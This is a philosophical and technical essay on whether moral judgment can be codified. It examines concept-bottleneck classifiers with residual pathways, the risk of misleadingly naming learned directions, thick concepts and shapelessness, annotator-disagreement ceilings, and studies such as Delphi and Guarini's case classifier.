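The features reached an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model, a black-box network trained to predict the same choices. Guessing gives 0.5, so the features achieved (0.672 − 0.5)/(0.766 − 0.5) = 65% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues report 67%, perhaps because they averaged the shares for each dataset. The features recovered 84% of what the full embeddings could predict. Most of the shortfall against the reward model was therefore already present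 in the embeddings, which lack some of the information the reward model uses.

The prediction seems to use every feature, whether or not its description later passed a test, so 67% may slightly overstate how well the named features predict. In one dataset, some participants had explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

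*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a bottleneck for similar data, a reward model that predicts people's choices from named attributes such as helpfulness and correctness. Adding unnamed vectors to such a model would be a small step towards a residual bottleneck for value judgments.

### Asking people what should count

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher at Duke University, and his co-authors ask people for relevant features before training a model. Their test case in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* is deciding which patient should receive a scarce kidney. They first ask participants which features of patients should and should not influence the decision. They then clarify the wording, remove duplicates, add features proposed by ethicists, and ask new participants whether they agree with the list.

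In early surveys, almost everyone accepted urgency, time on the waiting list, the likelihood of success, age, health and life expectancy. The vast majority rejected race, gender, religion, political beliefs and wealth. People disagreed about mental health, criminal records and the number of dependents. Transplant centres mostly do not consider dependents or criminal records, but many participants thought they should.

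A list like this could provide candidate words for a moral classifier, but the words need refining. For instance, age may matter only as a proxy for life expectancy, and researchers can check this by varying the two independently. Some features also interact. Having five children may count in a patient's favour, but perhaps not if the patient has a conviction for child abuse.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about such choices. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules for some features. A model that gives each feature a fixed weight would therefore make errors even if it had the right features. Six participants lacked confidence in their decisions, and some said more information about the patients might change their minds.

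Some errors do not come from a missing concept, because people answer the same moral question differently at different times. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between the same pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 participants, people gave their own most common answer at least 99% of the time, on average, for each of three easy choices. For three controversial choices, this fell to between 86% and 88%. Even a model that perfectly predicted each person's usual answers would therefore get 12% to 14% of the answers to these choices wrong. A residual fitted to a single answer from each person might partly memorise such fluctuations, and someone could then give them a plausible name.

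These studies can stand in for parts of a moral residual bottleneck. The Moral Machine study compares a readable model with an unrestricted one, and the work on preference data searches for features in free text. The kidney studies suggest where moral concepts might come from and how inconsistent one person's judgments are likely to be. None of them fits a long list of moral concepts to free-text descriptions of moral situations and then searches the residual for more.

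### How a wrong name can look right

Even a direction chosen at random has a nearest word, so a program that prints the nearest word will always print one. If 10,000 candidate words pointed in random directions in a 500-dimensional space, the word nearest to a randomly chosen direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.17 with it and account for only 3% of its squared length. Real word vectors are not spread out randomly, so the exact figures would differ.

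Descriptions based on examples have a similar problem, because a person or a language model can usually find something in common among the five highest-scoring cases for any direction. Movva and colleagues therefore tested each description on 300 new pairs of replies. A language model judged which reply in each pair fitted the description better, and the researchers kept the description if these judgments correlated significantly with the feature's values.

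This rules out names that are no better than chance, but a correlation of only about 0.18 is enough to pass if the significance threshold is corrected for the 32 features in one dataset. The test also used only pairs in which the feature was active, so it could not detect cases where the description applies but the feature is inactive.

Even an accurate description can mislead. In one dataset, people strongly disfavoured replies that emphasised sustainability. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what users had asked, so "brings up an irrelevant topic" might have been a better name. 75% of the people described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, which also suggests that the pattern did not come from indifference to the environment.

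Stammer and colleagues measured how well descriptions of their text concepts predicted activations on new documents. The correlations averaged 0.47 for news articles and 0.53 for medical abstracts. When they used a weaker teacher on the news articles, the average fell to 0.09, although the bottleneck was about as accurate as that teacher. A bottleneck with a small vocabulary can therefore match its teacher's accuracy even when the descriptions barely predict when its concepts are active. Stammer and colleagues recommend that people check automatically generated names, and they leave verifying their own naming method to future work.

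*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) shows how this problem can arise with moral concepts. In several language models, reversing the direction that separates positive from negative answer words reversed most or all of the difference in judgment between paired moral cases. But it had much the same effect on pairs that differed by a non-moral norm or only in a factual description. Someone who tested only moral cases might have named the direction "moral judgment".

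Controlled edits can expose such mistakes. The same paper pairs stories that share a scenario and verb but differ in who bears the consequence, which can turn a moral question into one about self-interest. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a language model rewrite a reply to remove a named property while changing as little else as possible. If a direction tracks betrayal, its value should fall when an editor removes the betrayal from a story but keeps the indignant tone, and should stay high when the editor removes the tone but keeps the betrayal.

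### A blind test for a proposed name

Edits test whether a direction responds to the named property. Testing whether the name can replace the direction would require people to apply the name without seeing the model. Such a test could have five steps.

1. Write down the name and a short definition, and make no further changes to either or to the model.
2. Collect new cases that nobody used to train the model or choose the name. They should include cases in which the direction's value is low.
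3. Ask several people to mark whether the name applies to each case. They should not see the model's verdicts or the direction's values, and other people should supply the moral verdicts.
4. Replace the direction's values with these marks, fit the label predictor again on half of the cases, and measure its accuracy on the rest.
5. Repeat the procedure with names that the same method produces for random directions.

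The result is the share of the direction's benefit that survives when people supply the values:

(A_marks − A_base) / (A_direction − A_base).

A_base is the accuracy without the new concept, and the other two terms are the accuracies with people's marks and with the direction's own values.

Suppose the vocabulary of the lying classifier contains only L, and a newly found direction identifies games perfectly. Adding this direction to a label predictor that allows interactions raises accuracy from 90% to 100%. The naming method labels the direction "playful", a word people apply to 80% of games and 10% of other acts, regardless of whether anyone lied. The correlation between their marks and the direction is 0.56, higher than the averages for Stammer and colleagues' text concepts. But because games are rare, only 47% of the acts marked "playful" are games, so the most accurate rule doesn't use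 the mark and accuracy stays at 90%.

If the method had called the direction "game" and people had marked 99% of acts correctly, accuracy would have been 99% and the name would have recovered nine tenths of the benefit. A failed test is therefore evidence against a particular name, and a better one may still exist. It is a separate question whether a remainder that no name fits would support the uncodifiability thesis.

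If people disagree about whether the name applies, its definition may be too vague, or applying it may itself take moral judgment. A name such as "unfair" could pass the test easily because applying it takes moral judgment.

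## Evaluative judgment inside the concept detectors

A moral classifier whose vocabulary includes words like "unfair" may need no residual. Suppose its named concepts are "cruel", "unfair" and "disrespectful", and its label predictor labels an act wrong if at least one of them applies. Suppose also that this rule reproduces every verdict of a panel of thoughtful people. The completeness score is then 1 without a residual, and the rule fits on one line. An engineer might claim to have codified the panel's morality.

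But nobody can apply her rule without deciding which acts are cruel, and that is often the hard part. A doctor who bluntly tells a patient that he has a month to live may be cruel, or may be the only person treating him as an adult. In the classifier, a neural network makes this decision, and the explanation shows only the outcome ("cruel: absent"). This differs from leakage because the evaluation is part of the concept, so the detector's value can match the true concept exactly and carry no other information.

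In the lying-in-a-game example, suppose people call an act "disrespectful" both when someone lies outside a game and when someone spoils a game by refusing to bluff. A single concept then replaces L, G and the interaction between them, and the rule becomes "wrong if disrespectful". The exception for games has moved from the rule into the detector.

Concept interventions also work differently in moral classifiers. A radiologist who overwrites "bone spur" corrects an observation that must still be converted into a grade by the rule, whereas a reviewer who overwrites "cruel" has already made a moral judgment, which is only carried through to the output.

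### When "wrong" is one of the concepts

In the limiting case, the vocabulary contains "wrong" itself. The detector for "wrong" is then the whole classifier, and the label predictor copies its output, which guarantees a completeness score of 1. Any classifier that beats guessing gets this score, even one that labels wearing a hat as wrong.

ConceptSHAP divides the completeness score among the concepts, but this does not expose the problem. If the vocabulary in the lying example contains L, G and "wrong", every set of concepts that includes "wrong" scores 1. Averaging over the six possible orders of adding the concepts gives about 0.53 to "wrong", 0.43 to L and 0.03 to G. "Wrong" gets the largest share even though it explains nothing, and adding it to the vocabulary reduces G's share from 0.10 to 0.03.

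An engineer would hardly put "wrong" on the list by accident. Thick concepts such as "cruel" are easier to overlook because they also describe.

### Williams on thick concepts

The name "thick concept" comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Williams thought that the world guides how people apply such concepts, and that the concepts in turn guide action. An act can be selfish only if the person puts themselves ahead of others to some degree, which is a matter of fact. If it is selfish, that often gives someone a reason not to do it. Williams thought that thin concepts, such as "wrong", guide action without the world guiding their use. (Moral realists would disagree, since they think there are facts about what is wrong.)

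Thick concepts suit a concept bottleneck because they depend on facts, which gives a detector something to learn. They also guide action, so a short rule can turn them into a verdict.

Thick concepts also tie the vocabulary to a moral outlook. Someone who rejects the sexual morality behind the word "lewd" can agree that an act was an overt sexual display and still refuse to call it lewd. If such a person annotates the data, the labels for "lewd" will conflict even though the annotators agree on the facts.

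Williams associated the step from thick concepts to thin ones with reflection. People who ask whether their traditional concepts are the right ones to use may abandon some of them. In a bottleneck, the step from thick to thin is a calculation with fixed weights, which provides no way to reject "lewd" as a bad concept.

### McDowell's outsider

In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), McDowell questions whether the factual side of an evaluative concept can always be separated from the evaluation. Roberts sets out McDowell's argument in detail in *Shapelessness and the Thick* (2011). McDowell is responding to R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie, who, on his reading, think that a person who judges something cruel detects an ordinary feature of the world and takes a certain attitude to it.

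McDowell argues that if this were always so, an outsider who did not share a community's values could still learn which acts its members call cruel. She would identify the ordinary feature they respond to and look for it in new cases. He doubts that she could always do this.

McDowell accepts that two acts can't differ in cruelty without differing in some other way. It follows that there is some factual difference between a cruel act and one that isn't cruel, but not that all cruel acts have a factual feature in common. Even with a very long list of cruel acts, all described in neutral terms, there may be no neutral way to group exactly those acts together.

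Simon Blackburn named this idea "shapelessness", as Väyrynen notes in *Shapelessness in Context*, which quotes examples from Margaret Little. Someone might be cruel by kicking a dog, making fun of a sensitive person, or forgetting to put a friend on the guest list for a party, but a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not cruel. Little thinks we can't say what the cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty.

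Roberts and Väyrynen both point out that McDowell claims only to remove a prejudice against shapelessness, not to prove it. Väyrynen also separates two versions of the thesis. The weak version is that the meaning of "cruel" does not include a neutral description that fits all cruel acts. The strong version is that cruel acts share no neutral similarity, not even one that people could discover only by investigation, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. An engineer who wants to replace "cruel" with neutral concepts needs to worry only about the strong version, because she can use any regularity she finds, whether or not it is part of the word's meaning.

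### Separating the description from the evaluation

A common reply is that we can separate a thick concept into a description and a thin evaluation. Elstein and Hurka (2009) defend a version of this view in *From Thick to Thin*. Using "tactful" as the example, Roberts compares four ways to separate the two. These lead to different expectations about a detector that uses only neutral descriptions.

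| What makes an act tactful | Does a neutral description fit exactly the tactful acts? | What a rule over neutral concepts could do |
|---|---|---|
| It has a specific neutral property T and is good because of T, which makes any act good | Yes, T itself | Match the word with a short rule |
| It has T and is good because of T, but nobody can codify when T makes an act good | No | Find T, but wrongly include some acts that have it |
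| It is good because of certain properties of a general kind, which the word does not specify and which make any act good | Yes, but the word's meaning does not reveal it | Match the word if the vocabulary includes the right properties |
| It is good because of properties of that kind, but these have nothing neutral in common from case to case | No | Fail on some new kinds of tactful act |

The general kind might be "something to do with concern for other people's feelings". Elstein and Hurka's proposals belong in the third row because, in them, evaluation picks out the exact properties, but these properties could still have a neutral description.

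All four analyses separate description from evaluation, but only two imply that a neutral description fits the tactful acts. So showing that a thick concept has two parts is not enough to answer McDowell. In Blackburn's example, the evaluation affects whom a word applies to, even though its descriptive part is clear. People who say "fat" with a sneer might not apply it to Pavarotti, because they find him far from contemptible in other ways.

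Philosophers who reject all four analyses think that calling an act tactful is an evaluation in its own right, not a way of calling it good. Roberts argues that they must also accept shapelessness. It can be tactful to slip away from a conversation unnoticed, but also to rudely interrupt someone who is about to blunder. A detector that relied on politeness would misclassify the interruption, and politeness may itself be evaluative.

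### Whether a learnable concept needs a pattern

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, object to shapelessness on different grounds. They point out how much our moral judgments depend on descriptive information. We might hear that someone broke a promise and conclude that the act was wrong. If we then learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, we may decide it was right. If we later learn that many more people died as a result, we may go back to our original judgment.

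People learn moral words from a finite number of examples and then apply them to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this would be impossible if moral words were shapeless, meaning that the things they apply to share no descriptive pattern. They also argue, as Tsu (2013) explains in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, that shapelessness violates the platitude that words apply to things because of how those things are.

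A neural detector for "cruel" seems to support them. It learns from a finite set of labelled stories, receives only text, and may then label new stories much as people do.

Defenders of shapelessness can reply that cruel acts have their cruelty in common, which Roberts describes as an evaluative similarity. Someone who shares the community's concerns can learn to recognise it, but an outsider may not. McDowell's point about adding 2 also applies, because a finite set of examples is compatible with more than one way of continuing. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* discusses how McDowell uses this point against non-cognitivists, who think moral judgments mainly express attitudes. Tsu concludes that Jackson, Pettit and Smith give no compelling reason to reject shapelessness.

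This reply shows that people can learn a concept even if no one could state a pattern for it in neutral terms. But it doesn't explain how people recognise the evaluative similarity. A child learns of other people's acts through sight and hearing, so the child's brain must get from ordinary features to the judgment "cruel". If people judge new cases reliably, some function from facts to judgments must describe what they do.

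That function is not a shape by Väyrynen's definition, which requires a real similarity that someone could understand without the evaluative concept. A few hundred million network weights don't provide one, even if they produce the right label every time. So Jackson, Pettit and Smith could be right that there is something to learn, while McDowell is right that an outsider could not grasp it as a similarity.

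### What a successful detector shows

The strength of the evidence a successful detector provides about shapelessness depends on how it was trained. McDowell's outsider can observe the neutral facts of each case and which acts the insiders call cruel. A network trained from scratch on neutral fact sheets with "cruel" labels is in much the same position. If it correctly labelled new kinds of cruelty, that would be evidence against the strong version of shapelessness.

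A detector built on a pretrained language model is a poor substitute for the outsider, because its training text is full of praise and blame. It may have learned to group acts by evaluative similarity because people write about them that way. The wording of the stories can also reveal the answer, as when a narrator partly judges a man by writing that he "smirked" as he told his wife the news.

Success on familiar cases would be weak evidence, since even an outsider could learn that people in this community call kicking a dog cruel. She would have trouble judging the forgotten party invitation if none of her examples involved leaving someone out.

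Väyrynen argues that many non-evaluative words, including "horse", "red" and "painful", are just as hard to define in independent terms as evaluative ones. Image classifiers recognise horses although nobody can write down a usable rule for horses in terms of pixels, and "cruel" may be hard to codify for similar reasons. McDowell could accept this, since he thinks that even arithmetic depends on a shared practice. But shapelessness would then be a general fact about concepts, so the lack of a statable rule would not be evidence that morality is special.

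### Three vocabularies for the same verdict

Suppose a man imitates a colleague's stammer at her farewell party. Everyone laughs except her. A classifier could explain its verdict in three ways.

| Vocabulary | Concepts present in this case | Rule | What the detectors must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical and psychological descriptions | he imitates her speech, she is present, she had asked him to stop, others laugh, she feels hurt | Probably long, with many interactions | Recognise events and states of mind |
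| Thick concepts | cruel, disrespectful | Short | Decide what counts as cruelty and disrespect |
| Verdict words | wrong | Copies the concept | Make the whole moral judgment |

Completeness should usually rise from the top row to the bottom. An annotator who marks "cruel" has considered the whole scene, including details that a list of thirty descriptions might omit. She has also weighed those details against each other, so one label can replace many neutral concepts and their interactions. An annotator who marks "wrong" has done all the weighing that the rule would otherwise do.

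This order is not mathematically necessary, because neutral descriptions detailed enough to determine every thick label would contain at least as much information about the verdict as the thick labels do. With unlimited descriptions and an unrestricted rule, the top row could also score 1. Thick concepts have the advantage when the vocabulary and the rule must both be short enough for a person to read. Even then, a badly chosen thick vocabulary, such as one that lacks a word for betrayal, can do worse than a good neutral one.

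The rule becomes less informative in the same order. With a rule stated in neutral descriptions, McDowell's outsider could work out the verdict on the stammer joke by checking the facts. The rule "cruel acts are wrong" helps her only if she can already recognise cruelty, and the rule that copies "wrong" doesn't help at all. A score of 0.80 from neutral descriptions may therefore show more progress in codifying morality than 0.95 from thick concepts.

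Some words are hard to assign to a row. Philippa Foot argued that an act is rude if it causes offence by indicating lack of respect, which she took to be a neutral description, but someone else might count "respect" as a thick concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even "honest" might be a borderline case.

### A proposed experiment with two levels

One could measure how much moral judgment a thick vocabulary hides by replacing each thick concept with a second bottleneck over neutral descriptions. No published study appears to have done this. The experiment could have five steps.

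1. Write several thousand short cases and remove evaluative words from them.
2. Ask one group of people for verdicts, another for thick labels and a third for neutral descriptions, so that nobody's verdict influences their other answers.
3. Fit a short rule that predicts the verdicts from the thick labels.
4. For each thick concept, fit a second rule that predicts its label from the neutral descriptions. Try a readable rule, such as a small decision tree, and then a flexible one.
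5. Feed the predicted thick labels into the rule from step 3, and test everything on kinds of case that were missing from training, such as cases about humour.

Accuracy alone would make the second bottlenecks look too good, because most acts are not cruel. A fairer score for thick concept *t* is

R_t = (A_t − m_t) / (H_t − m_t).

Here A_t is the accuracy of the second bottleneck, m_t is the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, and H_t is how often a new group of people agrees with the original labels. The score is 0 if the neutral descriptions don't help and 1 if they predict the label as well as other people do.

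Suppose "cruel", "unfair" and "disrespectful" each apply to 20% of acts, independently of each other, and an act is wrong if any of them applies. The thick labels predict every verdict, so they have a completeness score of 1. Suppose also that people agree perfectly on the labels, and that each second bottleneck is right 90% of the time, whether or not its concept applies. Always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time, so

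R_t = (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.50.

If the three bottlenecks make independent errors, the verdicts based only on neutral descriptions are right 83% of the time. Always answering "permissible" would be right 51% of the time, so the whole chain's score, corrected for that baseline, is 0.65. This is higher than 0.50 because a mistake about one concept often doesn't matter when another applies. This loss would not have been visible from the thick vocabulary's score, which is perfect.

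Because of Väyrynen's argument, the experiment also needs non-evaluative concepts for comparison. The researchers could remove "painful" from the neutral list and try to predict it from the remaining descriptions. If they could predict "painful" no better than "cruel", the result would be little evidence about evaluation in particular. If "cruel" were much harder to predict, evaluation might be the reason, but the list might also be missing more of the facts that matter for cruelty than of those that matter for pain. The researchers could look for these missing facts in the misjudged cases, add them to the list, and test the new list on further kinds of case.

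## What a residual can show about uncodifiable moral judgment

However many facts researchers add to such a list, a rule based on it may still misjudge some acts that a model with a residual pathway gets right. It takes three premises to conclude from this that the residual contains the part of moral judgment that nobody can codify.

1. With its residual, the model judges acts as a morally competent person does.
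2. The named concepts and the rule for combining them contain everything in that judgment that can be codified.
3. The residual contains the rest of that judgment and nothing else.

The lying-in-a-game example refutes a careless version of this argument, because one sentence codifies everything its residual does.

But suppose several teams of ethicists have spent years extending the vocabulary while keeping out words like "cruel". Suppose also that people supply the concept values and the rule may combine them in any way. If the residual still corrects verdicts on new cases, and every name proposed for it has failed the blind test, uncodifiable judgment would be a serious candidate explanation for those corrections. No published moral classifier comes close to meeting these conditions, and a claim that one did would need separate evidence for each.

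### Whether the model judges competently

Researchers usually judge a model's moral competence by how often it agrees with human labels. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments about everyday situations. On unseen examples from the same collection, Delphi gave the right judgment 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model of the time. Delphi classified killing a bear as "wrong". Its answer changed to "OK" when the purpose was to save a child, but not when it was to please a child.

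Delphi's mistakes are also informative. The researchers acknowledged "pervasive biases and inconsistencies", and Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes them as saying that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us*, Delphi rated "becoming a robot" as bad and "becoming a cyborg" as acceptable. If a residual pathway produced that difference, the difference would be hard to name, but few people would consider it moral insight.

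The training labels contained more than moral judgments. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the Delphi paper, points out that Delphi outputs "bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee as a Mormon. A residual fitted to such labels might contain medical advice and religious rules, both of which people can write down.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that no benchmark can establish whether a system's moral verdicts are correct, partly because such a benchmark assumes that objective moral facts exist. The argument about residuals requires only agreement with people whose judgment we trust. But someone still has to choose those people for their judgment, which recruiting crowdworkers doesn't do.

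Even close agreement on verdicts can hide different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected new labels from three people for each of 500 short moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority label 88% to 89% of the time. One question was whether a driver is supposed to pay with cash at a toll booth, and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong.

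For everyday wrongdoing, annotators and models could select several of ten principles, such as harm or promise-keeping. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both selected by the number at least one selected. The overlap averaged 0.42 between two annotators and 0.35 between an annotator and a model, so people differed from each other almost as much as they differed from the models. Machidon and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's stated reasons need not be the ones that produced its verdict. Still, if a model condemns the driver because of the theft, its residual might contain "theft" where a person would be thinking about what excuses a debt.

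### What else the residual may hold

The premise that the vocabulary contains everything codifiable is unsafe, because a concept list includes only what somebody thought of, had time to annotate and could fit into the budget, and people could codify more than that. The premise that the residual contains only moral judgment is also unsafe, because training rewards the use of any information that helps to predict the label.

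| Possible content | In the lying-in-a-game example | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| A missing concept | Games, if the vocabulary contains only L | Run the blind test on proposed names |
| A missing combination | The product of L and G, if the rule is linear | Allow interactions in the rule |
| Corrections of detector errors | Lies that the detector overlooked | Have people supply the concept values |
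| Duplicated concepts | The full verdict, as in residual B | Swap in concept values from another case |
| Cues from wording | The word "bluffed", if it appears only in stories about games | Have people retell the stories |
| Memorised label noise | One annotator's slip on one story | Use new cases and new annotators |

Wording can be a strong cue. In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) paired 10,000 actions from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had crowdworkers choose the less ethical action in each pair. In the training data, an action whose main verb was "ruining" was the less ethical one 92 times out of 110, and one whose main verb was "ordering" was the more ethical one 31 times out of 34. A simple classifier that used only words and short phrases scored 0.643 on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.5. The best neural network scored 0.783.

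Some of this is legitimate, since "ruining" describes a harm. But "ordering" may score well only because people order pizza more often than they give each other orders. A residual pathway can use both words, and its accuracy does not show which kind of cue it relies on.

### A ceiling set by disagreement

Label noise limits how well any model can do. Suppose every moral question in a dataset has a settled answer, and each annotator independently gives it 90% of the time. Two annotators then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in

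0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

of cases. A perfect model would match any one annotator 90% of the time. That is the noise ceiling, the best possible agreement with a single annotator on new cases.

If a bottleneck without a residual matches single annotators on 85% of new cases, it is only five points below the 90% ceiling. The 15% disagreement therefore overstates how much moral judgment the vocabulary misses. If q is the bottleneck's accuracy against the settled answers, then 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.85, so q is about 0.94. A residual that raises agreement with the annotators to 98% on the training data must have memorised some of their slips.

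The agreement rate alone does not determine the ceiling. Annotators could also reach 82% agreement by all giving the same answer to 64% of the questions and each tossing a coin on the other 36%, since 0.64 + 0.18 = 0.82. In that case, even an ideal model would match a single annotator only 82% of the time. The remaining disagreement would reflect real division, with no settled answer for a code to capture.

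Two annotators per question are not enough to distinguish these situations, and neither are three if both labels are about equally common, because all three would agree on 73% of the questions in either situation. Five annotators would all agree on 59% of the questions if everyone makes occasional slips, and on 66% if some questions are coin tosses. Shared mistakes make this harder, because annotators who all misread a story in the same way will agree on the wrong label.

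In the study by Machidon and colleagues, annotators agreed with each other 88.1% of the time, but the highest accuracy a model could reach depends on why they disagreed. If all annotators made occasional mistakes at the same rate, a perfect model would match the majority of three on about 99% of questions, and the best models would be ten points short. If the disagreement came from questions on which annotators were equally likely to give either answer, the ceiling would be 88.1%, which the best models have already reached. The ten-point gap that a residual seemed to close might therefore not exist.

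Agreement is much lower on harder questions. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), pairs drawn from three annotators agreed on the preferable action in 65% to 69% of 100 everyday dilemmas. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on what would benefit the person described, so misreading probably wasn't the main cause of their disagreement. If agreement is 66%, the ceiling on a classifier's accuracy is 78% if the disagreements come from independent mistakes, and 66% if some dilemmas are equally likely to get either answer and annotators agree on the rest.

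Lourie and colleagues developed a better estimate for data with more votes per case. They treat the votes on a case as random draws from that case's split of opinion, and estimate from the whole dataset how such splits are distributed. They then calculate the expected score of an ideal classifier that is given every split. On the paired actions, the ideal score was 0.846 and human performance was 0.804. On the full stories, where readers had to say who was in the wrong, the ideal score was 0.707 and human performance was 0.490. A classifier could therefore score higher than a person, because a person gives one opinion while the ideal classifier's answer is based on which way the community leans.

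A residual that learns what forum members usually think may come closer to this ideal than any single person does. But it would be learning public opinion, and McDowell's kind person might sometimes be in the minority.

### Three senses of "codifiable"

If a residual still improves the verdicts after all these checks, whether this supports the uncodifiability thesis depends on what "codifiable" means. The term has at least three possible meanings.

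In the weakest sense, a judgment is codifiable if a finite program computes it. Every trained network, including any residual pathway, is such a program. If the uncodifiability thesis used this sense, a successful moral classifier would refute it, with or without a residual.

In another sense, a judgment is codifiable if someone can state a standard for it that a person can survey, meaning take in as a whole and use in reasoning. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini (2010) suspects that even a principle as long as one encyclopaedia volume would be too long for this. Computers can handle much more, and he calculates that the 200 million lines of code in one version of the Debian operating system would fill about 1,000 volumes. Because the limit comes from human cognition, a principle that is too long for us might suit a creature with a better memory.

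A judgment may also be codifiable in the sense that someone without moral sensitivity could apply the standard, as McDowell's outsider would have to. Some surveyable standards, such as "cruel acts are wrong", can't be applied this way. Conversely, an outsider could follow a decision tree by answering thirty yes-or-no questions about neutral facts for each act, even though the whole tree might have a billion endpoints, too many for anyone to survey.

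Trained weights are codifiable only in the weakest sense. The outsider could run the network to get a verdict, but that would be like asking a kind neighbour for one, rather than applying a standard to the facts of the act. If running the network counts as applying a standard, the third sense is no different from the first.

McDowell's thesis is about rules that a person could state, so it is compatible with a residual pathway that computes every correct verdict. But such a pathway would not support the thesis, because what the weights compute may have a short description that nobody has found.

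### Guarini's moral case classifier

Dancy answered Jackson, Pettit and Smith's objection about learning by pointing to neural networks, which might learn from examples and handle new cases without using moral principles. If he is right, an unnamed pathway might be a natural place to look for judgment without rules.

*Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) describes a small network built to test this suggestion. In each case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, and the description usually includes some motives or consequences. The network receives the description one phrase at a time, while 24 internal units build a representation of the whole case. A single output unit then classifies the act as permissible or impermissible. In a companion paper, *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons*, Guarini reports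 training the network on 59 cases and testing it on 267 others.

Some of the cases resemble Judith Jarvis Thomson's thought experiment in which you wake up connected to a famous violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself. Guarini trained the network to permit letting someone die to escape an imposed burden, but not killing someone to escape it. A strong holist might say that "killing to escape a burden" is an indivisible whole that counts against an act, and that its parts contribute nothing on their own.

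To test this, Guarini gave the network the parts separately. Given only "Jill kills Jack", it output "impermissible". When he replaced the verb with a blank input that the network had never encountered and added that freedom from an imposed burden resulted, it output "permissible". He also found that the network's internal representation of a case of killing to escape a burden was closer to those of the permissible cases than to those of the impermissible ones, although the final output was "impermissible".

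Guarini explains that in this network, killing always counts against an act and freedom from a burden always counts in its favour. Only their relative strength differs between the internal units and the output. He calls such a pattern a contributory standard because it fixes whether a feature counts for or against an act, but not how much. If the combination were indivisible, he argues, it would be hard to explain why adding freedom from a burden to a case reliably moves its representation towards the permissible side.

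This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a network contains no moral standards just because nobody wrote any into it. It is weaker evidence about networks in general, because Guarini chose the target verdicts, and each feature may already have counted in a constant direction in them. If he had trained the network on the lying-in-a-game table, a lie would have had to count in opposite directions inside and outside games. So what a network contains depends on the verdicts it learns, and learning them supports neither Dancy nor his critics.

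Guarini also describes an intermediate possibility. Planning may make a bank robber's killing worse, but an army's killing less bad if the army plans a defensive operation to keep the killing from getting out of hand. If there were too many such influences to survey, people could still state that killing counts against an act, but not how much. They would lose even that standard if there were too many conditions on whether killing counts against an act at all. A residual that only adjusts how strongly a feature counts would therefore leave much more of morality codifiable than one that reverses whether it counts for or against an act.

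### The residual as a learned skill

A defender of McDowell may think that the search for hidden standards misses the point. A network, like McDowell's pupil, learns from examples and then manages new cases. *Rules*, an essay that treats moral knowledge as a skill, argues that no living creature could find the relevant rules among the huge number it would need and apply them in time, and it looks to neural network models for a better account. On this view, the residual may be a small part of the skill McDowell described. Its being a finite program is no objection, since a kind person's brain may be one too.

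I find this the most attractive version of the idea, but it fits a whole network better than a residual. McDowell's kind person uses the same sensitivity to recognise an act as cruel and to see which consideration matters most, rather than applying a code and then correcting its output. If he is right, we have little reason to expect the uncodifiable part to collect in the one pathway that engineers left unnamed. Some of it would be in the concept detectors, and what remained for the residual would depend on the choice of vocabulary.

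The comparison with a skilled person is also incomplete, because a kind person acts for reasons and can discuss them, if only by pointing out what someone else has overlooked. Guarini accepts that his network cannot represent or offer reasons, although he suggests that a further system might use the similarities between cases that the network has learned. Today's language models produce reasons, but the toll-booth case shows how far these may differ from the reasons people give. Reliable verdicts on new cases would therefore be evidence of only part of the skill.

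### What a fixed set of cases leaves open

A score measures how one code does on one set of cases, so it can neither prove nor refute the uncodifiability thesis. A proof would have to show that every possible code fails somewhere, and a refutation would need a code that is right in every case, including cases nobody has imagined yet.

If a code makes no mistakes on 500 randomly chosen cases, we can say with 95% confidence that it errs on fewer than about 0.6% of cases drawn in the same way. This bound doesn't apply to the counterexamples philosophers care about, because people construct those to break the code. *A Word on Machine Ethics* also questions whether anyone could tell that a collection like Delphi's is a representative sample of moral situations.

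Particularists have a further reason to distrust the extrapolation. Nate Jackson (2016) explains in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* that, on their view, one can't infer from a feature's importance in one imaginary case that it must have the same importance elsewhere. A low score is just as inconclusive, since the next code might do better. Tracking how scores change as people improve the code and critics look for new cases would be more informative.

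### Three tests

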